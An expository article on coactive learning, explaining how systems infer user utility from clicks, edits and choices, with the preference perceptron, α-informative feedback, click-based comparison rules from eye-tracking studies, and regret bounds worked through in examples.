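# Learning what a user values from clicks, edits and corrections, without ever seeing a utility score

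## The problem: feedback that is better than what was shown, but not the best

Coactive learning is a model of machine learning in which a system learns what a person wants from how they respond to its results. The system presents a result, and the person's reaction reveals another result they would have preferred. The system learns from that pair. It gets no ratings, and it usually never finds out what the best possible result would have been.

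Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) named this model coactive learning in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The paper opens with three examples. A search engine answers a query with the documents [A, B, C, D], and the searcher clicks B and D. An online service recommends film A, but the viewer browses the collection and rents film B. A reader machine-translates a wiki page and corrects some of the text.

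We can infer from the clicks that the searcher would have preferred the order [B, D, A, C]. The viewer preferred film B to film A, and the reader preferred the corrected translation to the original. This feedback doesn't identify the best result. The most useful document may be on a page the searcher never opened, the viewer may have missed a better film while browsing, and people who fix a translation tend to stop once it is good enough. The users also didn't say how much better the preferred result was.

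Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011) described the same model a year earlier in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*. They called it "online preference learning", used only the search and film examples, and proved a first guarantee for it. The 2012 conference paper added the name "coactive learning", the translation example and a study of real searchers. The journal version, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), added more algorithms and much larger experiments. By then, other researchers had applied the model to robotics.

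### The model

The system receives a context x, such as a search query or a page to translate, and responds with an object y. An object can be highly structured. For example, a ranking of ten documents is one object, and the same documents in another order are a different object. Ten documents have about 3.6 million orderings, so a user can't rate them all.

The utility U(x, y) is how good object y is for the user in context x. The system does not know this function. It learns only that the improved object, written ȳ, has a higher utility than the object it presented:

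U(x, ȳ) > U(x, y)

This information is ordinal, because it ranks two objects without showing how much better one is than the other. Cardinal information would measure that difference. Suppose film A is worth 2 to the viewer, film B is worth 4, and the best film in the collection is worth 10. When the viewer rents B, the system learns only that B is better than A, which it would also have learned if B had been worth 9.9.

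A comparison between two films is of little use for the next recommendation unless films have something in common. The feature map φ(x, y) provides this by describing any object in its context as a list of numbers. For rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims took a list of features for each of the top five documents, divided each list by the logarithm of one plus the document's position, and added them up, so that documents near the top count for more. They then assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the features:

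U(x, y) = w⋆ · φ(x, y)

Here w⋆ is a list of weights, one per feature, and learning the user's utility means estimating those weights. The user doesn't need to know them either. For example, a searcher can click the more recent of two articles without being able to say how much weight they give to recency.

In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a context and presents the object with the highest utility under its current weights. It infers an improved object from what the user does in response, then adjusts its weights. The simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, does this by adding the features of the improved object and subtracting those of the presented object. The next context may be one the system has not encountered before.

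In Shivaswamy and Joachims' model of this feedback, the user looks for the object with the highest utility but searches only some of the possibilities, such as the results on the first page, the films on one shelf, or the few rewordings that come to mind. Economists call such a person boundedly rational. The system can go through millions of results, which the user cannot, but it needs the user to recognise which ones are better.

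Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, allowed the user's contribution to be smaller than the original papers did. They considered problems where finding the best solution may be computationally infeasible and the expert can make only small, local improvements to a candidate. They also changed the goal to minimising the expert's effort over time.

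### Regret

The usual measure of success is regret, the utility lost by presenting the system's objects instead of the best ones. With y⋆ for the best object in a context and the subscript t for the round, the average regret after T rounds is

REG = (1/T) · Σₜ [U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

If the system presents the film worth 2 when the best is worth 10, its regret for that round is 8. If its regret in the next two rounds is 5 and 2, the average regret so far is 5. Coactive learning compares the system with the best object for each context, which is a stricter standard than in much of the theory of online learning, where an algorithm learns round by round as data arrive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), for example, compares its learner with the single best fixed action in hindsight.

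The system can reduce its regret without computing it, even though regret is a sum of utilities and the system never sees a utility. Similarly, a walker in fog can reach the top of a hill by always stepping upwards, without knowing how far away the top is. Each update of the preference perceptron raises the overlap between the estimated weights and w⋆ by exactly U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y), so we can track these utility differences in a proof even though the algorithm never uses them.

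In experiments, the researcher has to define the user's utility function first. Shivaswamy and Joachims used a Yahoo dataset that rates each document's relevance to its query from zero to four. They fitted weights to all the ratings, used the result as w⋆, and showed the learner only pairs of rankings. For films they used a million ratings by 6,040 people, built the film features from half of the people, and fitted a separate w⋆ for each person in the other half. The regret curves therefore measure how fast the learner recovers a fitted formula. Actual ratings follow such a formula only roughly, and when the simulated searchers acted on the raw ratings instead, the regret on web search levelled off above zero.

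The scale of utility is also arbitrary. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) studies a problem closely related to coactive learning, in which the learner recommends an option and then sees which one the user took, ideally the best available. Doubling all the user's weights doubles the regret but changes none of the choices, so the choices can reveal only the direction of w⋆, not its length. A regret of 0.3 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale, but a regret that falls towards zero does so on any scale.

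That neighbouring model also measures regret differently, against what the user chose. When the user errs, the gap to the best option is this regret plus the user's own shortfall. Later in the year, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, gave an algorithm whose total regret against the user's choices stays below a fixed limit over any number of rounds, provided that the user always chooses optimally. Otherwise the limit grows with the square root of the user's total shortfall. Coactive learning measures regret against the best object, which is a harder standard, even though the feedback may be far from the best.

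### Who chooses what to compare

Three other kinds of feedback are better known than coactive feedback. In the bandit setting, named after slot machines, the learner sees a score only for the option it tried. The standard example in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) is medical treatment, where a doctor observes how a patient does only on the treatment given. In the expert setting, the learner sees the scores of all options after each round, just as an investor can look up the price of every share, including those outside the portfolio. In dueling feedback, the learner sees no scores. It offers two options and the user picks one, as in "Do you prefer fish or chicken?"

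The three films from before, worth 2, 4 and 10, show what each kind delivers.

| Feedback | What the system presents | What comes back | Who chose film B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | film A | "A is worth 2" | B does not come up |
| Expert | film A | "A is worth 2, B 4, C 10" | nobody has to |
| Dueling | films A and B | "B is better than A" | the system |
| Coactive | film A | "B is better than A" | the user |

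The last two rows deliver the same sentence but pose very different learning problems because of exploration, which means trying options whose value is still uncertain. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that a learner with expert feedback can skip exploration, because it sees the loss of every option anyway. A bandit learner has to spend some rounds on options that may well be bad. So does a dueling learner, and its regret counts both options in the pair. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes a common definition in which each round's regret is the average amount by which the two options fall short of the best one. This regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which teaches it nothing.

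In coactive learning, the user does the exploring. The system presents its best guess each time, and the user finds something better. Shivaswamy and Joachims compared a coactive algorithm, the preference perceptron, with a dueling algorithm that changes its weights slightly in a random direction, mixes the old and new rankings into one list, and keeps the change if the user prefers the new ranking. On simulated web searches, the preference perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what the dueling algorithm had reached after about 28,000, even though the dueling algorithm ran with the best of 25 settings, picked in hindsight. The exact ratio is specific to one early dueling algorithm and simulated users, but the explanation is more general. When objects have many features, most random changes to the weights don't help, while a real improvement shows at least roughly which direction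 to move them.

Language models can also learn from either comparisons or improvements. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns from their choices. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, observe that this is dueling feedback, because both responses come from the model. If a user instead edits a draft, the second text comes from the user, and no one has to be paid to compare responses. Methods built for comparisons can still use the edit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that an improvement can be read as a comparison between the improved version and the original.

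When exploration is left to users, the system learns of improvements only among the results they look at. If everyone stops at the first page, an excellent document on page five may never enter a comparison. Whether this prevents the system from learning well depends on how far the user's improvements close the gap in utility between the object shown and the best one.

### α-informative feedback

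"Better" is too weak a requirement by itself. A user whose improvements were always real but vanishingly small would satisfy it and teach the system almost nothing. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore compare the improvement with the room for improvement. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α · [U(x, y⋆) − U(x, y)]

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. In the film example the object presented is worth 2, the improved object 4 and the best 10. The viewer gained 2 out of a possible 8, so α = 0.25. With α = 1 the user would have to come back with the best object every time.

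The required gain shrinks as the system improves. With an α of 0.25, presenting a film worth 2 requires a gain of 2, but presenting one worth 8 requires only 0.5. Suppose the same context came up every time and the system presented the last improved object. Each round would close a quarter of the remaining gap, from 8 to 6 to 4.5, and after ten rounds less than half a unit would be left. Shivaswamy and Joachims regard the case of finitely many contexts as trivial for this sort of reason. But a search engine keeps receiving new queries, and an improved ranking for one query can't be reused for the next, though the estimate of the weights can.

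People do not meet any such condition every time, so the definition allows for a slack, written ξ, which is the amount by which a piece of feedback falls short:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) = α · [U(x, y⋆) − U(x, y)] − ξ

If α is still 0.25 and the system again presents the film worth 2, the required gain is 2. If the user picks a film worth 3, the slack ξ is 1. If the user picks a film worth 1, which is worse than the one shown, the slack is 3. If the user picks a film worth 7, the slack is −3. The 2012 paper required ξ to be zero or more, but the 2015 version allows negative values, so good rounds can offset bad ones in the basic guarantee.

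With a suitable slack, this equation can describe any behaviour, including that of a user who clicks at random, so the only real assumption about users is how large the slacks are. Their size depends partly on the choice of α. At α = 0.125, the feedback has to achieve a gain of only 1, and the film worth 3 has no slack, but the guarantees are weaker because their bounds are divided by α. The algorithm needs neither α nor the slacks, so the analyst can choose whichever α gives the best bound after the fact.

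A weaker version of the condition requires it to hold only on average over the user's possible reactions. Suppose the viewer picks the film worth 7 half the time and the film worth 1 the other half. The gains are 5 and −1, which average to 2, exactly the gain required when α = 0.25, even though half the comparisons are false. Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated such users by mixing real improvements with randomly generated objects. Regret still went to zero, and after many rounds their regret curve was close to the one for consistent users.

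### Comparisons that are sometimes wrong

Slack records errors without making any assumption about when they happen. The Bradley–Terry model does make one. It holds that the chance of preferring one object to another depends on the difference d between their utilities:

P(the user prefers ȳ to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), with d = U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y)

When d = 0, the user is equally likely to prefer either object. With a difference of 1, the user prefers the better object 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, as between the films worth 2 and 4, 88% of the time. The user would prefer the film worth 2 to the film worth 10 only about three times in ten thousand. Errors are therefore more likely when the objects are close in value and choosing the worse one loses little.

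*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to work on chess that Zermelo published in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The older form gives each item a positive strength π and sets the chance that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), which is equivalent to the logistic form if utility is the logarithm of strength. One way to derive the formula is to require that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at about 7.3 to 1. The best-known alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

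Under this model, noise in a user's choices carries information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. A perfectly consistent user reveals only the order of the options, but if a user prefers B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time, we can infer that the utility gap between C and A is twice the gap between B and A. Comparisons alone can therefore reveal differences in utility, though not absolute values, since adding the same constant to every utility changes no choices. Tucker and colleagues rely on this to connect users' preferences with the scores inside a language model. In practice nobody asks a user to repeat the same comparison a hundred times, so the learner has to pool different comparisons and rely on its model of utility to link them.

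However, the resulting unit of utility depends on how reliably a person chooses. A difference of 1 means that the person picks the option they value more 73% of the time, so a careful chooser and a careless one with the same tastes get different utilities. The formula also attributes every pattern in the choices to utility. If searchers click the top result partly because it is at the top, a learner that relies on the formula alone will assign that result a higher utility.

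## Turning clicks and browsing into comparisons

The simplest way to learn from clicks, counting each one as a point for the result that received it, fails because searchers look at only the first ten or so links and click the most promising of them, whether the list is good or bad. Even the most relevant document would get no clicks at position 10,000. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) shows the problem with logs from LASER, a university search engine that had run three ranking methods. People who judged the results found that the methods differed substantially in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3.

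Joachims proposed reading clicks as comparisons. In his example, a searcher types "support vector machine", a machine-learning method, and clicks links 1, 3 and 7. If the searcher read the list from the top, they saw link 2 and passed over it before clicking link 3. They therefore probably found link 3 more relevant than link 2, and link 7 more relevant than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on link 1 yields no comparison, because there was no link above it.

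To test whether a system could learn from such comparisons, Joachims built a search engine that merged the results of five others. About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund used it, and it learned a ranking from 260 of their queries. He also added artificial comparisons that placed each clicked link above 50 random ones, to stabilise the learning. He then showed the users lists that drew almost equally on the learned ranking and on Google's, without marking the source of each link. The users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. On the other 46 queries, they clicked equal numbers from each, or nothing.

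### What searchers look at before they click

The inference depends on the searcher having seen the links they skipped. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) checked this with an eye tracker in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, which extends a 2005 conference paper. Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions. Five required finding a particular web page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and five required finding a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

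The first phase had 34 students, and the tracker gave usable data for 29 of them. The second had 22, with usable data for 16. Each student in the second phase saw one of three versions of Google's results: the normal ranking, the ranking with its top two links swapped, or the top ten links in reverse order. None suspected manipulation. Judges then used the abstracts (the title, snippet and address shown for each link) to rank the results by relevance to the question. For the second phase, they also judged the pages behind the links.

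The students generally read downwards, but they didn't look at every link. Before clicking link 3, they had looked at link 2 in 83% of cases and at link 1 in 74%. They had looked at the link just below the one they clicked only about half the time. So a "skipped" link is sometimes one the student never saw, although the tracker also missed some glances, including some at the clicked link itself.

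Students looked at the first two links about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first link was often better, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. In the second phase, students clicked the first link in 15 of the 24 cases where they clicked just one of the two and the judges preferred the second abstract. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because they suspect the students trusted Google's ordering. Clicks also depended on the quality of the rest of the list. When the ranking was reversed, students clicked links that the judges considered less relevant on average.

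Both effects distort click counts, but they distort comparisons less. A searcher who trusts the ranking blindly and clicks the top link produces no comparison, because there are no links above it. A click on the best of ten poor links shows only that that link is better than the ones above it. The rule also works without an estimate of how strong the position effect is, unlike the statistical corrections researchers have developed since.

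### How often the comparisons are right

Joachims and colleagues tried several variants of the rule. The table shows how each one applies to a searcher who clicks links 1, 3 and 7, in that order, in a list of ten. The last three columns give the percentage of comparisons that matched the judges' preferences. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Rule | Comparisons inferred | First phase, abstracts | Second phase, abstracts | Second phase, pages |
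|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked link beats skipped links above it | 3 > 2; 7 > 2, 4, 5, 6 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 78.2 |
| Same, but only for the last click | 7 > 2, 4, 5, 6 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Clicked link beats the skipped link just above it | 3 > 2; 7 > 6 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Clicked link beats the unclicked link just below it | 1 > 2; 3 > 4; 7 > 8 | 84.1 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| Later click beats earlier click | 3 > 1; 7 > 1, 3 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 64.3 |
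| *Two judges compared with each other* | | *89.5* | *82.5* | *86.4* |

The original rule comes fairly close to the agreement between two judges. Restricting it to the last click helps slightly, because comparisons from earlier clicks were right only 67% of the time in the first phase. The order of the clicks by itself is a poor guide.

The rule that compares a clicked link with the one below it has the highest score in the first phase, but that score is misleading. The rule's comparisons always favour the higher link, so they can only confirm the system's existing ranking. Because Google's ranking was mostly right, the rule would have matched the judges 62% of the time even if every student had blindly clicked the first link.

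About 40% of the queries in the second phase received no click. These are still useful if the searcher tries again. Suppose someone types "oed", clicks nothing, then types "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result. Since people usually look at the top two links, we can infer that the clicked result is better than the top two for "oed". Such comparisons matched the judges' view of the abstracts 84% of the time overall and 87% when the lists were reversed.

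Comparisons across queries were less accurate when the searcher had clicked something in the earlier list. A result clicked later beat the links skipped earlier in 70% of cases, and in 55% when the lists were reversed. Joachims and colleagues suggest this happened because the earlier list was no longer on the screen, so the students had to compare from memory.

### The coactive rule

Coactive learning needs a whole improved object, such as a better ranking. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct one from a chain of queries by taking the first query's ranking and putting every result the user clicked during the chain at the top. Suppose "oed" returns [A, B, C, D] and the user clicks C, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks E, which wasn't in the first ranking. The improved ranking is [C, E, A, B, D].

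Suppose judges rate the relevance of these documents from 0 to 5, and A gets 0, B 1, C 3, D 1 and E 5. Shivaswamy and Joachims calculate a ranking's utility by dividing each document's score by the logarithm of one plus its position, then adding the results. With logarithms to base 2, the original ranking is worth 2.6, the improved ranking 7.0, and the best ranking, [E, C, B, D, A], 7.8. The feedback closed about 84% of the gap between the original and best rankings, so it is α-informative with α = 0.84, even though the searcher never produced the best ranking.

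If all the clicks fall in the first list, this rule is closely related to the one from 2002, because moving the clicked links to the top in their original order reverses exactly the pairs where a clicked link was below a skipped one. With clicks from later queries, the coactive rule goes further and, in the example, places E above D, which the searcher may never have looked at.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the rule on 16 students from the second phase of the eye-tracking study. For each of the ten questions, they used relevance scores from five judges to compare the ranking inferred from a student's clicks with the ranking the student saw first. The inferred ranking was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10%, and equally good in about 30%. In 88% of the ties, the rule had left the ranking unchanged because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. A learner can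 easily detect and ignore these rounds. Among the rounds that changed the utility, about one in seven lowered it.

The inferred rankings were also mostly improvements when the students received the swapped or reversed lists. A reversed list makes good results harder to find but is easier to improve on. The result is encouraging for a system that starts with poor rankings, because it needs reliable feedback from the beginning. The reversed condition doesn't show what happens when rankings are much better than Google's were at the time. Users might then click only the top result in most rounds, and the remaining improvements would be small.

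The study was also small, with only about five participants in each condition, all of them young, experienced searchers. They answered set questions using a page of ten links from which the researchers had removed the advertising. The study didn't cover browsing for entertainment or fake clicks meant to manipulate the ranking. Many search pages now place an AI-written answer above the links, and streaming services and video feeds have different layouts.

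*Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) shows how much the layout matters, using eye-tracking data from 2,375 screens on which 87 people chose a film to watch. Each screen had ten rows of fifteen films, with five films per row visible at first. Before clicking, people had looked at nearly all the visible films in the rows above their choice, and usually at the visible films to its right. They rarely scrolled sideways except in the row they chose from.

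A rule for this layout could therefore treat the visible films on both sides of the chosen one as passed over, but not the ten hidden films in each row above. Something like trust bias would still affect the comparisons. In the second column, people clicked 3.9% of the films they had looked at in the first row and 1.3% of those in the sixth, although the rows were in random order.

### Choosing something other than the recommendation

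When a service recommends film A and the viewer browses and rents film B instead, a system using the coactive rule infers that B is better than A for that viewer. If the viewer takes A, there are no two films to compare, so the system learns nothing from that round.

The inference fails if the viewer didn't notice the recommendation or had already seen the film. Even when the viewer considered both films, the choice shows only which one they expected to enjoy more, since they hadn't watched either. The search study gives a rough idea of how reliable such expectations are. Comparisons from the original click rule matched the judges 83% of the time when the judges saw only the abstracts, and 78% when they saw the pages themselves.

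Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the click rule on people, but they only simulated the film viewers. When other films were rated higher than the recommended one, the simulated viewer picked either the one with the smallest improvement or the highest-rated one. The system then removed both the recommended and the chosen film from later rounds. Regret was higher than with error-free feedback because the ratings were rounded. These experiments show how a learner performs when choices are imprecise, but only under the assumption that viewers prefer the film they pick to the recommended one.

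People may also choose with the algorithm in mind. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) observes that users now change behaviour that researchers once considered natural, in order to influence their feeds. Someone might skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it, and a rule that compares videos would count the skip as dislike.

### No response and time spent

A searcher who leaves without clicking may have found the answer in a snippet or may have given up. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) shows that how far people scroll is ambiguous in the same way. In Ma's model, inspecting each result takes effort but also gives the searcher an idea of how good the rest of the page is. A searcher who stops after one result may have found what they wanted, found the result so poor that the rest didn't seem worth reading, or intended to check only one from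 the start.

In this model, people stop searching after a very good or very bad result and continue after a mediocre one. How far they scroll therefore doesn't consistently rise or fall with satisfaction. A later purchase or booking can distinguish satisfied searchers from disappointed ones. Scrolling is still informative across many sessions if the learner has a good model of why people stop. Ma trained rankings on scrolling data from the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu, and these rankings agreed with expert judgments more closely than comparable ones trained on clicks.

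Time spent is just as hard to interpret. Search researchers have often treated more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign of satisfaction. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined whether such signals predict satisfaction with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. If someone reads a linked page for a long time, the overview may have failed to answer their question, or it may have made them curious about something else.

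Wang and colleagues measured how well several predictors correlated with users' own five-point ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. They used data from a laboratory study with 31 people and logs from a commercial search engine.

| Predictor | Laboratory | Search logs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on time spent | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Simple rule based on clicks and rephrased queries | 0.23 | 0.18 |
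| Language model that interprets each action in context | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The language model received the query, the overview and the text of the linked pages along with the user's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues withheld the behaviour in the laboratory data, the correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.29. Clicks and reading time therefore contain information about satisfaction, but a fixed rule captures little of it. Even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

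In video feeds, a video's length affects how long people watch it. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects for this by comparing each watch time with what is usual for that user and that video. This turns a raw duration into a relative preference. Surveys can also reveal interest that doesn't show up in watch time, likes or shares.

The short-video company Kuaishou collects this kind of survey data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the app sometimes asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below the video. Users who said yes had responded to the video more positively than they usually do, for example by watching longer or liking it, and those who said no had responded less positively, so behaviour does follow satisfaction on average. But the question appears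 on only about 0.5% of views, and users answer it under 2% of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. It also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so users can't rate videos they skip immediately.

### Checking a rule before learning from it

Someone building a new system should first choose a rule that fits its layout. The rule should compare the chosen item only with items that the user very probably saw. Identifying those items may require a small eye-tracking study, or at least a record of what was on the screen. A lack of clicks should count only when a later action explains it, such as a second query that leads to a click.

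The next step is to check the rule against a small judged sample. Judges should see the presented and the inferred objects in random order, without knowing which is which. For matters of taste, asking the users themselves is better. If the judges agree with 160 of 200 inferred comparisons, agreement is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The sample should include some deliberately worse results, as the reversed condition did, because a rule may work only when the system is already good.

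The builder should then drop the rounds in which the rule leaves the object unchanged. The preference perceptron ignores these rounds, since its update is zero when the two objects are identical, but including them lowers the measured error rate. In the study with 16 students, the inferred ranking was worse in about 10% of all cases, but in about 14% of those where the utility changed. The builder should still count the dropped rounds. If their share rises, the system may have improved, or users may have stopped looking further down.

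Finally, the error rate needs a correction for the judges' own mistakes. If the rule is wrong with probability r and a judge with probability j, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

(1 − r)(1 − j) + r · j

In the first phase of the eye-tracking study, two judges agreed 89.5% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5.6% of the time if their errors were independent. The original click rule agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Some of the 19% disagreement came from the judges' own errors, so the rule's error rate was about 15%. This estimate is rough because a misleading abstract can fool both the searcher and the judge.

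The size of the errors also matters, because coactive learning's guarantees depend on how much utility the feedback gains on average. A rule that is right 85% of the time, gaining 1 unit when right and losing 6 when wrong, has an average gain slightly below zero.

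## Updating the estimate of the user's utility

Once a system has inferred an improved object from a user's behaviour, it has to adjust its estimate of the user's weights. The basic coactive algorithm, the preference perceptron of Shivaswamy and Joachims, does this in five lines:

1. Start with every weight at zero.
2. Receive a context x.
3. Present the object y with the highest score, w · φ(x, y).
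4. Observe the improved object ȳ.
5. Replace w with w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), then go back to line 2.

Line 5 raises the weight of each feature that the improved object has more of than the object shown, and lowers the weight of each feature it has less of. If searchers keep preferring newer articles to the ones they were shown, the weight on recency rises. The algorithm needs no learning rate, because halving every step would halve all the weights and leave the objects in the same order.

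The update resembles that of the perceptron, a classic algorithm for sorting examples into classes. However, the preference perceptron needs only a better answer than the one it gave in each round, rather than the correct answer. Its guarantee limits the utility lost instead of the number of mistakes.

### A run in four rounds

Suppose there are three objects with two features each: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). The user's hidden weights are (2, 3), so A is worth 2, B is worth 3 and C is worth 3.5. The same three objects are available in every round.

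| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Shown | Returned | Regret | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | B | 1.5 | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1, 1, 0 | B | C | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.7) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.7) | −0.3, 0.7, 0.28 | B | C | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.56 | C | C | 0 | (0.4, 0.4) |

In round 1 all scores are equal, and the system happens to show A. In round 2 the user prefers C to B, but one update isn't enough to change the recommendation, so the system shows B again in round 3. From round 4 on it shows C. The user then has nothing better to return, so the weights stop changing and total regret stays at 2.5.

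The learner now finds the best object, but it scores A and B equally, even though the user's first correction was that B is better than A. The perceptron uses each comparison once and doesn't store it, and the next two updates cancelled what the perceptron had learned from the first. No later feedback will fix this while C is available, so good recommendations don't show that the weights are right.

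A single wrong response can also temporarily undo the learning. Suppose the user returns A in round 4 by mistake. The weights become (0.7, −0.3), and the system shows A in round 5 and B in round 6 before it shows C again. The mistake adds 2 units of regret.

### Why the regret falls

For any value of α, the average regret of the preference perceptron after T rounds satisfies

REG ≤ (average slack)/α + 2R‖w⋆‖/(α√T)

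The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is an upper limit on the length of any object's feature list. Shivaswamy and Joachims already gave this bound in 2011. The short proof shows how a learner can reduce a quantity it never observes.

The first step is to show that the weights grow slowly. Write Δ for the update in a round, φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y). The squared length of the new weights is

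‖w + Δ‖² = ‖w‖² + 2 w · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The middle term is zero or negative because the system presented the object with the highest score under w, so the improved object can't have scored higher. The last term is at most 4R², because two lists of length R or less differ by at most 2R. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds the length is at most 2R√T, so a hundred times as many rounds raise this limit only tenfold.

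The second step concerns the overlap between the learned weights and the true ones, w · w⋆. As noted earlier, each update changes it by exactly the utility gained, w⋆ · Δ. The overlap after T rounds is therefore the sum of all the users' improvements:

w · w⋆ = Σₜ [U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

These two facts together limit the loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap of two lists is never more than the product of their lengths, so the improvements add up to at most 2R‖w⋆‖√T. If users made improvements of the same size in every round, the sum would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed this limit, so the average improvement has to shrink as T grows.

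Small improvements could also mean that users had stopped looking for better objects, and the α-informative condition covers this case. It sets each improvement equal to α times the regret of that round, minus the slack. Putting this into the limit gives

α · (total regret) − (total slack) ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖√T

Dividing by αT gives the bound.

In the example, the overlap rises from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 2, increasing each time by the user's improvement of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The squared length of the weights goes from 2 to 0.58 to 0.32, far below the limits of 4, 8 and 12, so the bound is loose here. With R = 1, ‖w⋆‖ = 3.6 and α = 2/3, the bound is 10.8/√T. The regret in any one round is at most 1.5, so the bound is uninformative for the first 52 rounds. By then, the actual average regret is below 0.05.

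The proof also shows why the algorithm doesn't need to know α. The first two steps, which involve the algorithm, don't use α. We use it only at the end, to convert improvements into regret, and that conversion is valid for every α as long as we calculate the slacks with the same value.

Slack raises the limit on average regret much more when it is persistent than when it is rare. With α = 0.25, one round with a slack of 3 adds 12 to the limit on total regret, or about 0.001 per round over 10,000 rounds. A slack of 3 in every tenth round, with none in between, adds 1.2 to the limit on average regret, and more data won't reduce that amount. If the α-informative condition holds only on average over the user's possible reactions, the same argument gives a limit on expected regret.

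The bound holds for any sequence of contexts, which may change every round and needn't come from a fixed distribution. The number of features doesn't appear in the bound, but the lengths of the feature vectors and of the true weight vector do.

### When every round raises a new question

No coactive algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. To prove this, Shivaswamy and Joachims constructed a problem in which nothing the learner has seen helps with the next round.

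The system answers yes or no in each of T rounds, and the right answer in each round depends on a feature that appears in no other round. The user's weight on that feature has size 1/√T and whichever sign makes the system's answer wrong. The user then returns the right answer, so the feedback is as good as it can be, with α = 1 and no slack. But it reveals only that feature's weight, which doesn't help the system in later rounds.

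Each wrong answer loses 2/√T of utility. With 100 rounds, each weight has size 0.1, each mistake loses 0.2, and the average regret is 0.2. With 10,000 rounds, the average regret is 0.02. In this problem R and ‖w⋆‖ are both 1, so the perceptron's upper bound is 2/√T, which exactly equals the average regret.

In this construction, we set the weights after seeing the learner's answers, but we could also set them before the first round. If the learner doesn't randomise, we can work out all its answers in advance and fix the weights accordingly. If it randomises, we can give the weights random signs, which makes half the answers wrong on average, so the regret is half as large but falls at the same rate.

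### When the number of features is fixed

This argument requires as many features as rounds, but a film service may have a few dozen features and millions of rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims ended their 2015 paper by asking whether a fixed number of features allows lower regret. Research on online inverse linear optimization, the related problem from the first section in which the learner sees which option the user took, suggests that it does.

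*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a medical resident. For each patient, the resident recommends one of several interventions and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. The attending weighs d attributes, such as effectiveness, recovery time and cost, and always chooses the best intervention by those weights, but never states them. In coactive learning terms, this is feedback with α = 1 and no slack.

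Results in this field are usually stated as total regret, which is T times the average. The perceptron's average regret shrinks as 1/√T, so its total regret grows as √T. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, who introduced the online version of the problem in 2017, obtained the same rate. One of their methods, gradient descent, updates the weights almost exactly as the perceptron does.

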